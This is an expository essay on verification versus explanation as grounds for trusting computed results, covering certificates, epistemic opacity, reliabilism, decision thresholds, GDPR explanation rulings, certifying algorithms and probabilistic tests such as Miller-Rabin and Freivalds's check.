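# Verification and explanation as grounds for trusting a computed result

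## Checking a result and explaining it

Verification and explanation are two grounds for trusting a computed result. A result here is any definite claim that a computation produces, such as a number, a yes or no, a theorem or a prediction. Verification, or a check, is a procedure that other people can repeat to test whether the result is right. An explanation is an accurate account of why the particular result holds, simple enough for a person to understand. The choice between them comes up in mathematics, computing, medicine and artificial intelligence, wherever a machine returns an answer that nobody could have reached by hand.

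A result can be verified without being explained. For example, 9 divides every number that uses each of the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. There are 362,880 such numbers, and a computer can divide them all in a moment and find no remainder. Anyone with another computer can repeat the test. This verifies the claim, but the result still looks like a coincidence. The explanation is that every power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9 (10 is 9 + 1, 100 is 99 + 1). A 7 in the hundreds place therefore equals 7 × 99 plus 7, which leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 9. It follows that any whole number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits 1 to 9 add up to 45, which is 5 × 9, so 9 divides the number whatever order they are in.

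A person understands a result when they can use its explanation to say what would change the result and to apply the idea to new cases. Somebody who has followed the argument about digits can predict that the claim fails without the 5, because the remaining digits add up to 40, and can see that the same trick works for division by 3. The list of successful divisions supports neither inference. Philosophers describe the difference similarly. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, while knowing very little else about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) presents understanding as having to do with how things depend on one another.

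Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, pointed out in the 1960s that a bad explanation can resolve a person's puzzlement as well as a good one. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of conspiracy theories, which can make people feel they understand something when they don't. That an account satisfies its audience is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

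A result can sometimes be verified without redoing the work that produced it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A person could check this by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would find a divisor, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. If the program also prints the factors 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to confirm the result. The pair of factors is a certificate, extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm a result.

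The work saved by checking an answer instead of searching for it grows quickly with the size of the problem, because a search has to deal with every candidate and a check deals only with the answer. Multiplying two 30-digit primes with a pencil takes an afternoon. Recovering them from their product by trying primes in order means first trying about 1.5 × 10²⁷ smaller primes, which would take about 48 billion years at a billion per second. Cleverer methods can factor a number of that size in moments, but they also slow down as the numbers grow, much more steeply than multiplication does.

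### The fact and the reason why

The distinction goes back at least to the fourth century BC. Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, separated understanding a fact from understanding the reason why, and built two arguments out of the same materials to show the difference:

- The planets do not twinkle. What does not twinkle is near. So the planets are near.
- The planets are near. What is near does not twinkle. So the planets do not twinkle.

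Aristotle can argue that the planets are near because they do not twinkle, or that they do not twinkle because they are near. Both arguments are valid, but only the second gives the reason why, since nearness is the cause. The first argues from a sign and proves only the fact. Aristotle could turn one into the other because he took everything near not to twinkle and everything that does not twinkle to be near. Where a sign and its cause do not always occur together, he noted, an argument from the sign proves only the fact. Even without giving the reason, the argument from twinkling works as a check, since anyone can look at the planets again. Its reliability depends on the rule that what does not twinkle is near, for which Aristotle relied on induction or perception.

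Aristotle also had a way of catching false reasons. His example is the claim that a wall does not breathe because it is not an animal. If not being an animal were the reason a thing does not breathe, then being an animal would be the reason a thing breathes, and Aristotle held that some animals do not breathe. Not being an animal is enough to show that the wall does not breathe, but it is not the reason. This test is close to the one for understanding given above, since both involve changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the result changes with it.

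According to Aristotle, people normally establish a fact before looking for the reason. They find out whether there is an eclipse, then ask why. An observer on the moon would need neither inquiry, because they would see the earth blocking the sun's light and learn both answers at once.

Some two thousand years later, Arnauld and Nicole used the distinction to criticize mathematicians in *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, the 1662 textbook that philosophers usually call the Port-Royal Logic. They admired geometers for keeping controversy out of their books, but complained that geometers paid more attention "to convincing the mind than to enlightening it". They objected particularly to proofs by reduction to absurdity, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an impossibility, because such proofs show that a claim is true without showing why.

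Arnauld and Nicole also objected to proofs that rely on things remote from the theorem. Euclid proves Pythagoras's theorem, that the square on the longest side of a right-angled triangle equals the squares on the other two sides together, by showing that some extra triangles are equal. Arnauld and Nicole argued that the theorem depends on the proportions of the lines, not on those triangles, and that a single extra line is enough to show these proportions. If the longest side is *c* and the others are *a* and *b*, a perpendicular from the right angle onto *c* cuts it into a piece *p* next to *a* and a piece *q* next to *b*. Each of the two small triangles has the same shape as the whole, so *a*/*c* = *p*/*a* and *b*/*c* = *q*/*b*. That gives *a*² = *pc* and *b*² = *qc*, and adding them gives *a*² + *b*² = (*p* + *q*)*c* = *c*².

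The Port-Royal Logic gives one practical reason for wanting more from Euclid than a sound proof. Arnauld and Nicole claimed that when people know something through its natural reasons, they retain it by judgment, whereas a conclusion that rests on a roundabout proof is easily forgotten and hard to recover. They treated this as obvious and gave no evidence for it, though it could be tested. Geometers replied that it is better to prove things invincibly by an unnatural route than to risk error by a natural one. Arnauld and Nicole found this very reasonable and agreed that assurance against mistakes comes first. They denied only that geometers had to choose, and Arnauld wrote his own geometry to make the point.

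Mathematicians still object to proofs that might establish a result without explaining it. Gregory Brumfiel refused to use a whole class of proofs for this reason in a 1979 book on geometry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008). However, there is no general agreement about which proofs explain their results.

### Opaque computations

For many computations, nobody can follow every step the way a reader of Euclid can follow every line. Humphreys (2008) calls this epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to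 know them all. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out two reasons a person may be unable to check every step of a computation. The person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them as it goes, or may have every step on paper but be unable to check them all in the time a human being has. Durán and Formanek's example of a process that is not opaque is a program that prints a short greeting, written in machine code by someone who knows how the processor's circuits work. That person can justify every step. If the program is long enough, the same person can no longer do this, even with the same knowledge of the circuits.

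Taken literally, the definition makes a process opaque to anyone who misses even one relevant step, which would make much of ordinary life opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is better treated as a matter of degree. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) writes about current AI and makes opacity depend on whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to make it.

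Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, since good programmers build software in separate modules that let them find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also produces opacity, because a module works by hiding its details from its users. Both points seem right. Modular design makes it easier to find a fault in a given part, but it does not let anyone see all the parts at once.

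Opacity concerns how a result was reached, so it settles less than one might expect about whether the result can be checked or explained. If an opaque program prints 83 and 97, we can confirm its answer by multiplying them, without knowing how the program found them. A fully transparent process may still explain nothing. Someone could read through all 362,880 divisions without seeing why they leave no remainder. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a larger example. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

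### Two views of justification

Whether a person can be justified in believing the output of a process that nobody can follow depends on what justification requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the believer, which most of them take to mean reasons the believer can find by reflection. Externalists hold that other facts can count, above all whether the belief came from a process that tends to get things right.

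*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gave the reliability view its standard form. Goldman dropped the usual assumption that a person with a justified belief can state the justification. On his view, a belief is justified if it was caused by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence can therefore still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence, even if they can no longer defend the belief. Reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises, so Goldman requires it to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true. The same standard suits a computer program, since its results can be no better than its data.

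Goldman himself saw a difficulty in this, because how reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it. A program might do well on "medical images" but badly on "images from this hospital's old scanner", and a scan from that machine fits both descriptions.

The best-known case against the view is Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that it is possible. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour holds that the belief is still unjustified. A person who accepts the output of an unfamiliar program that happens to be always right is in much the same position.

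Some externalists reply with cases that favor their view. Amia Srinivasan describes a dinner guest who becomes convinced, correctly, that her host is racist from cues she cannot name, and Srinivasan counts the belief as justified. Others deny that knowledge requires justification. They cite people who reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how, and who may therefore know a chick's sex without being justified in believing it. A third group requires reliability and some further condition on the believer, which lets them agree with BonJour about Norman and remain externalists.

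None of these positions requires an explanation of the result. Internalists ask for reasons to *believe* a claim, and "it does not twinkle" is a good reason to believe that a planet is near. A person who has multiplied 83 by 97 can state a reason for thinking that 8,051 is not prime, and has used a reliable method, so the belief meets either standard. The positions differ when someone accepts a machine's result without checking it. If the machine is reliable, that may be enough for Goldman, but an internalist will ask what reason the person had to think it was reliable. Durán and Formanek extend Goldman's approach to simulations under the name "computational reliabilism".

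### The four combinations

Since a result can have either ground without the other, there are four cases.

| | Someone can explain it | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | 9 divides every number that uses the digits 1 to 9 once each. A computer has tried them all, and the digit sum shows why. | A program finds a school timetable with no clashes. Anyone can go through it and confirm this, but nobody knows why this arrangement works. |
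| **Not checked** | A program calculates that a new shelf will sag by 4 mm. A carpenter can say why it will sag, but nobody has measured it or redone the sum. | A program predicts that a certain borrower will default within five years. Nobody can follow its working, and the five years are not up. |

In the shelf example, the carpenter strictly has only a candidate explanation. An explanation has to be true of the case, and nobody can be sure that the carpenter's account is true until someone has checked it.

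Both grounds also come in degrees, which a table with four boxes doesn't show. The carpenter may be able to explain that the board sags because it is thin and the span is long, and that a thicker board would sag less, but not why it sags 4 mm rather than 6. An engineer with the formula for bending could explain that too.

Checks differ in how often they accept wrong results. Clerks used to test multiplications by casting out nines, which uses the digit rule again. In 83 × 97 = 8,051, the digits of 83 add up to 11, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 9, and those of 97 add up to 16, which leaves 7. Since 2 × 7 is 14, the product should leave remainder 5, and it does, because the digits of 8,051 add up to 14. A wrong answer picked at random would pass this test about one time in nine. This probability of accepting a wrong result is the test's false-pass rate, and it depends on where the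 errors come from. If a clerk swaps two digits and writes 8,501, the error will always pass, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. Carefully redoing the multiplication would catch the slip, but it means doing the work twice.

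## What the result is needed for

How sure someone needs to be of a computed result, and whether they need an explanation of it, depends on what they will use it for. For example, checking a multiplication by casting out nines misses about one random error in nine, which is acceptable when working out how much paint to buy but not a dose of morphine. Anyone deciding whether to accept a result should therefore first consider how they will use it.

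### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a person can either act on a result or leave things as they are. If they act and the result is right, they gain a benefit *B*. If they act and it is wrong, they suffer a loss *L*. If *p* is the probability that the result is right, acting brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and leaving things alone brings nothing. Acting is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

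*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, then *L* = 99 and *B* = 1, and *p* must be above 0.99. If the two are equal, *p* need only be above 0.5. Both amounts are relative to what would happen if the person did nothing. When doing nothing is harmful, as for a patient who gets worse without treatment, avoiding that harm counts toward *B* and lowers the threshold.

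Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) applies the same rule to a skater at the edge of a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so *p* is 0.8. If falling in would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the threshold is 0.5 and the skater should go. If the water is deep and falling in would be twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to about 0.95 and the skater should stay on the bank, even though *p* is still 0.8. The threshold can also be very low. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that people should inquire even if they may never find knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, Socrates is right as long as the chance of success is above 1 in 1,001.

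Jeffrey warns that sums of money are only a rough stand-in for *B* and *L*. A bet of $1,000 against $1,000 has the same ratio as a bet of $1 against $1, but a person of moderate means could sensibly take the $1 bet and refuse the $1,000 one.

Often nobody can give a defensible value for *p*. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that in such cases people choose the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent who knows what each person fears, though he conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right and that he could not say when. A person can often avoid the problem by working out the threshold first. If the threshold is 0.6, there is no need to settle whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.97.

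### What a passed check does to the probability

The chance that a result is right once it has passed a check depends on how often the check accepts wrong results and on the prior probability, which is how likely the result was to be right before anyone checked it. So if a check accepts only one wrong result in 1,000, a result that passes does not necessarily have a 99.9% chance of being right.

Suppose a check passes every right result and 0.1% of wrong ones. If 1% of results are right, then out of 100,000 results, all 1,000 right ones pass, along with 99 of the 99,000 wrong ones, so about 91% of the results that pass are right. If only one result in a million is right, then out of a million results, the right one passes along with about 1,000 wrong ones, so a result that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being right. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a much-tested claim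 about whole numbers, had a very low prior probability of being right.

| Probability before any check | After one passed check | After two independent passed checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50% |

The last column assumes that an error missed by the first check is no more likely than any other error to be missed by the second. Repeating the same check may not satisfy this assumption. If a clerk writes 8,501 for 8,051, casting out nines will miss the error every time, because the digits of both numbers have the same sum.

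The arithmetic is easier in odds, meaning the probability that a result is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A passed check divides the odds by its false-pass rate, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 multiplies them by 1,000. The rule for acting also has a simple form in odds: act when they are greater than *L*/*B*. Putting the two together gives the false-pass rate that a check needs if a pass is to justify acting:

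false-pass rate < prior odds × *B*/*L*.

With a prior of 1%, the odds that the result is right are 1 to 99. If a mistake is 99 times as bad as a success is good, the check must accept fewer than one wrong result in about 9,800 to justify using the result. The check in the example, which raised the probability that the result is right to 91%, isn't good enough. With a prior of one in a million and the same stakes, the check would have to accept fewer than one wrong result in about 99 million.

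Two people who agree about everything in the check can still disagree about whether to accept the result, because they started with different priors. A prior is easiest to defend when someone has counted how often similar results turned out right, which isn't possible for the first result of its kind.

### Who sets the threshold

Many programs print a verdict, such as "safe" or "tumor", without a probability. Someone has already chosen the threshold for that verdict, and may have had quite different stakes in mind from the user's.

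Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the claim that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had thought about it in those terms.

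Rudner's evidence from ordinary practice was the significance level, the rate at which a statistical test may accept a false hypothesis. Researchers commonly used 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and no theory determined which to use. In a footnote, Rudner describes the 5% level as being wrong once in every twenty times, which overlooks the prior probability that a hypothesis is true. Suppose 1% of 100,000 tested hypotheses are true. Even if a test at the 5% level accepted all 1,000 true ones, it would also accept 4,950 false ones, so about 83% of the hypotheses it accepted would be false. Correcting this error doesn't weaken his argument and, if anything, makes the choice of level matter more.

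Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by pointing out that scientists take the same kind of risk well before they reach a conclusion, for example when they classify a borderline tissue sample. Earlier philosophers had hoped to keep values out of at least one part of science. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they separated the discovery of an idea from its justification and reserved justification for reason and evidence alone.

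Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give it to children, and a veterinarian whether to give it to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch is safe is the same for both, but it might be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will mislead one of them. Using the strictest standard for everybody would be wrong for every less demanding use. The difficulty is worse for a scientific law, which people will apply in situations that nobody has thought of yet. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report the probability and let each user apply their own threshold.

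Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.97 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His answer is consistent, but it leaves unclear what scientists are doing when they publish a number. He acknowledged that his view also needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, would be hard to put into practice, and does not resemble real science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability beside them. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

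Jeffrey's advice seems sound for computed results even if his account of science is not. Someone who gets only a verdict should ask what probability it was based on, or at least what threshold the program's makers chose. A known false-pass rate is even more useful, because the physician and the veterinarian can each put it into the formula above with their own stakes. Rudner's point still applies to whoever estimated the rate, since they had to decide when they had tested enough.

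### When truth is enough

For some purposes, all that matters is how likely a result is to be right. A school can use a clash-free timetable without knowing why that arrangement works. A mathematician who cites a theorem in a proof needs the theorem to be true as stated, and the proof is no weaker if the mathematician does not know why the theorem holds. A doctor may rely on a prediction that has been accurate for similar patients. All three use the result only under conditions where it has already been tested or proved.

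An explanation becomes important when a result is used outside the conditions in which it was checked. The claim that 9 divides every number that uses the digits 1 to 9 once each is about numbers written in base ten. A programmer working in another base would replace 9 with that base's highest digit. The claim then holds in base eight, where 7 divides every number that uses the digits 1 to 7 once each, but fails in base seven, where 6 divides none of the numbers that use the digits 1 to 6 once each. The 362,880 divisions in base ten can't predict this failure, but the explanation can. In any base, the highest digit divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of that number's digits. The digits 1 to 7 add up to 28, which is a multiple of 7, while the digits 1 to 6 add up to 21, which is not a multiple of 6. With a little more algebra, the programmer can prove that the claim holds in every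 even base and fails in every odd one.

An explanation also helps with repairs. Casting out nines can show a clerk that a product is wrong, but not which digit to change. A carpenter who knows why a shelf sags can fix it with a thicker board or a shorter span, but someone who knows only that it sags 4 mm would have to guess.

Recomputing a result and checking it again can replace an explanation when both take little effort and a failed attempt does no harm. If a teacher leaves, for example, the school can run its timetable program again and check the new timetable for clashes. Nobody needs to understand either version. Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for an explanation when each one means building another bridge or treating another patient.

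### Explanations owed to the person affected

A result often affects someone other than the person who uses it. A lender may need only an accurate credit score, but the borrower may have a right to an explanation however accurate the score is. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

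The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasoning, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

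The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the test of understanding given earlier, that a person can say what would change the result. Her right to an explanation did not depend on whether the score was accurate. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision, or give their own view of it, without understanding why it went against them.

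An explanation can be false, as the one in this case appeared to be, so it may need checking too. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed giving the customer a list of the scores that the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test what the agency told her. Such a list involves other people's data. The CJEU ruled that a company which objects for that reason, or to protect trade secrets, must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally let trade secrets override the right of access. The customer may therefore have to rely on a court to check the explanation for her.

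National courts have since focused on when the duty arises. The CJEU had held in 2023 that a score can count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to give him an explanation, and a lower court upheld the order because a bad score could have led the company to refuse him payment by invoice or installments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the duty requires an actual decision that affected him, and the lower court had not found one.

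Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar line on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA won its appeals, and the cases go back to a court in Dresden. But Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the written reasons were less favorable to it. Where a score decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse by making a general appeal to business secrecy. If a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will also presume that the score caused it.

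Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes that presumption but objects that people can now look inside the system only after it has harmed them. This is a real drawback, because somebody who knew how the score worked might have avoided the refusal. The restriction follows from treating the explanation as a means of contesting a decision, since without a decision there is nothing to contest. The right to verify one's personal data is not restricted in this way, because the CJEU placed it under the general right of access. Someone who has not yet been refused can still ask what a credit bureau holds on them and have mistakes corrected.

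## Answers that come with a cheap check

A certificate, such as the factors 83 and 97 for 8,051, lets a person confirm an answer without trusting the program that found it. A method that supplies one with every answer is called a *certifying algorithm*. The user passes the input, answer and certificate to a separate and much simpler program, the checker, which accepts or rejects them. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than 100 such methods were known, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory algorithms course.

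Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions show that 21 divides both numbers, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. A certifying program would also print the multipliers 7 and −3, which satisfy 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 3,234 − 3,213 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides 3,234 and 3,213, so it divides their difference, 21, and can't be larger than 21. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor produces these multipliers with a little extra bookkeeping, but the user doesn't need to know that to check the answer, or even know that such multipliers always exist.

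The user must understand why an accepted certificate proves the answer. McConnell and colleagues consider this as important as the simplicity of the checker, since otherwise the user has only exchanged trust in one program for trust in another. If the checker rejects, either the answer is wrong or only the certificate is, so the user should not rely on the answer.

Certificates also make programs easier to test. Programmers usually test a program on inputs whose answers they already know, which are often the easy ones, but a certifying program is tested every time someone uses it.

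### The planarity test in LEDA

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favor certificates after a mistake in LEDA, their library of programs for networks and geometry. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1991 LEDA's programmers added a program that tested for planarity by a well-known fast method, and they tried it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no lines crossing. It took them some days to find the bug.

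The method's inventors had proved it correct, but the program that implemented it contained a mistake. McConnell and colleagues point out that users had been willing to accept a bare answer of "non-planar" partly because they knew the method was correct.

When a graph was planar, the program already supplied a layout that users could check. For non-planar graphs, Mehlhorn and Näher used Kazimierz Kuratowski's theorem that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns. One pattern is five points, each joined to the other four. The other is two groups of three points, with each point joined to every point in the other group. Either pattern may have extra points along its lines. The new program found the pattern by going through the lines one at a time and deleting each one whose removal left the graph non-planar. This was slow on large graphs, and Mehlhorn and Näher later found a way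 to find the pattern as quickly as the original test ran.

To rely on such a certificate, a user needs to know that nobody can draw the patterns without a crossing. By Euler's formula, the number of points plus the number of regions, including the outside, equals the number of lines plus 2 in any connected drawing without crossings. Five points all joined to each other have 10 lines, so a drawing of them without crossings would have 7 regions. Each region would have at least 3 lines around it, so the 7 regions would need at least 21 sides of lines. But each line has only two sides, so 10 lines have only 20. A similar count rules out the other pattern.

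The user doesn't need Kuratowski's much harder proof that every non-planar graph contains one of the patterns. If his theorem were false, the program would sometimes fail to produce a certificate, but the certificates it did produce would still be valid.

A checker can have bugs too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports an error in one of LEDA's checkers, found during a formal proof of the checker's correctness. The checker was for programs that pair up points of a graph that are joined by a line, as a manager might pair up colleagues who are willing to work together. It did not confirm that a line joined the two points in each pair, so it could have accepted a pairing of colleagues who had refused each other. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that an error goes unnoticed only if the program produces a wrong output and the checker misses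 it. That is much less likely than either fault alone if the two are independent, but they may not be if the same person wrote both programs and misunderstood the problem.

### Certifying that no solution exists

You can prove that a clash-free timetable exists by producing one, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible timetable, and often nobody knows a short way to do that.

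Computer scientists usually study this difficulty with lists of conditions on yes-or-no choices, such as "Ann or Ben is on duty". If some set of choices meets all the conditions, those choices are the certificate, which is no longer than the list of people. If none does, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations to rule out with only 60 people, which is more than a billion billion. A *resolution proof* can rule them all out without listing them. Each step combines two conditions into a new one. For example, "Ann or Ben is on duty" and "Ann is off duty or Cal is on duty" together imply "Ben or Cal is on duty". The proof ends when two conditions directly contradict each other. Anyone can check a step, but McConnell and colleagues warn that the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found another kind of certificate that is always short, or proved that none exists.

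Claims that a solution is the best possible have the same difficulty, because they are claims that no better solution exists. A team led by David Applegate certified the shortest tour through 85,900 cities. To certify a tour, a program divides all possible tours into those that use a particular road and those that don't, then divides each group again, and so on. For each group that remains, it shows that no tour in the group can be shorter than the one it found. The checker has to confirm that these groups together include every possible tour and that none of them can contain a shorter one.

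A negative answer can have a short certificate when one small structure rules out every candidate. One of Kuratowski's patterns in a graph shows that it can't be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. A loop of odd length shows that a graph's points can't be split into two groups with every line running between the groups. In linear programming, the mathematics of dividing up limited resources, a set of multipliers can prove that no solution is better than the one found.

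### Testing for primes

If a full proof would take too long, a person may prefer a quick test with a small chance of error. Calling a number prime is also a negative claim, since it means that the number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. Trying every possible divisor would take far too long for a number with hundreds of digits. There are faster ways to prove that a number is prime, but the quickest tests in common use neither look for divisors nor prove the result.

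The simplest test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. Testing 91 with *a* = 2 means finding the remainder of 2⁹⁰ on division by 91, which takes only a few steps. Since 2¹² is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves remainder 1, and so does 2⁸⁴, which is (2¹²)⁷. Since 2⁹⁰ is 2⁸⁴ × 2⁶, it leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers.

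This proves that 91 is composite by showing that it lacks a property every prime has, but it gives no factor of 91 and no hint of where to look for one. Aristotle's argument from twinkling similarly shows that the planets are near without explaining why they are near. For a number as small as 91, a few divisions give 7 × 13. For a number of several hundred digits, a computer can do the test almost instantly by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder each time, even if nobody ever finds the factors.

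Passing Fermat's test proves much less than failing it. The composite number 91 passes when *a*, called the base, is 3. 3⁶ is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, and 3⁹⁰ is a power of 3⁶, so dividing 3⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 1, just as it would if 91 were prime. In all, 91 passes with 34 of the 88 bases from 2 to 89. Trying more bases usually exposes a composite number, but Carmichael numbers pass with every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A Carmichael number with only very large prime factors will pass with almost any base that a person tries.

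Gary Miller and Michael Rabin closed this gap with a second property of primes. If *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and *n* − 1, because *n* must divide *x*² − 1, which is (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. The tester halves the exponent *n* − 1 until it is odd, raises the base to that odd power, and then squares the result repeatedly until the exponent is *n* − 1 again, as in Fermat's test. The number passes, as every prime does, if the first remainder is 1 or if *n* − 1 appears before the last squaring.

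For 91, halving 90 once gives 45. With base 3, 3⁴⁵ leaves remainder 27 when divided by 91, and 27² leaves remainder 1, although 27 is neither 1 nor 90. So base 3, with which 91 passes Fermat's test, shows here that 91 is composite. The factors are easy to recover, because 91 divides 26 × 28 and shares the factor 13 with 26 and the factor 7 with 28. A large composite number usually fails as 91 did with base 2, which gives no information about its factors.

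Rabin proved that every odd composite number, including Carmichael numbers, passes the test with at most a quarter of the possible bases. For example, 91 passes with 16 of the 88 bases from 2 to 89. If the tester picks a new base at random for each of *k* rounds, the chance that a composite number passes them all is at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after ten rounds. The test can be wrong only when it calls a number prime.

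The chance that a number which has passed is composite depends on the prior as well as the false-pass rate. Easwaran (2009) calculates it with Bayes's theorem in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*. Among numbers of about 300 digits, roughly one in 690 is prime. If a randomly chosen one passes ten rounds, the odds that it is prime are at least 1,500 to 1. After 20 rounds they are at least 1.5 billion to 1. Easwaran warns against taking such a prior too seriously, because looking at the last digit is enough to change it. But each extra round passed multiplies the odds by at least 4, so a few more rounds can make up for almost any reasonable disagreement about the prior.

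### Checking a matrix product

A random check can also take much less computation than repeating a calculation. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program instead returns a matrix *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so one entry is wrong.

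Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors in 1977. The checker picks a list *x* of random zeros and ones, one for each column. It multiplies *B* by *x* and then *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Bx*) without ever working out *AB*. It also multiplies *C* by *x*. If *C* is right, the two answers must agree. For two-by-two matrices there are only four possible lists:

| *x* | *A*(*Bx*) | *Cx* | Outcome |
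|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | The error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | The error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

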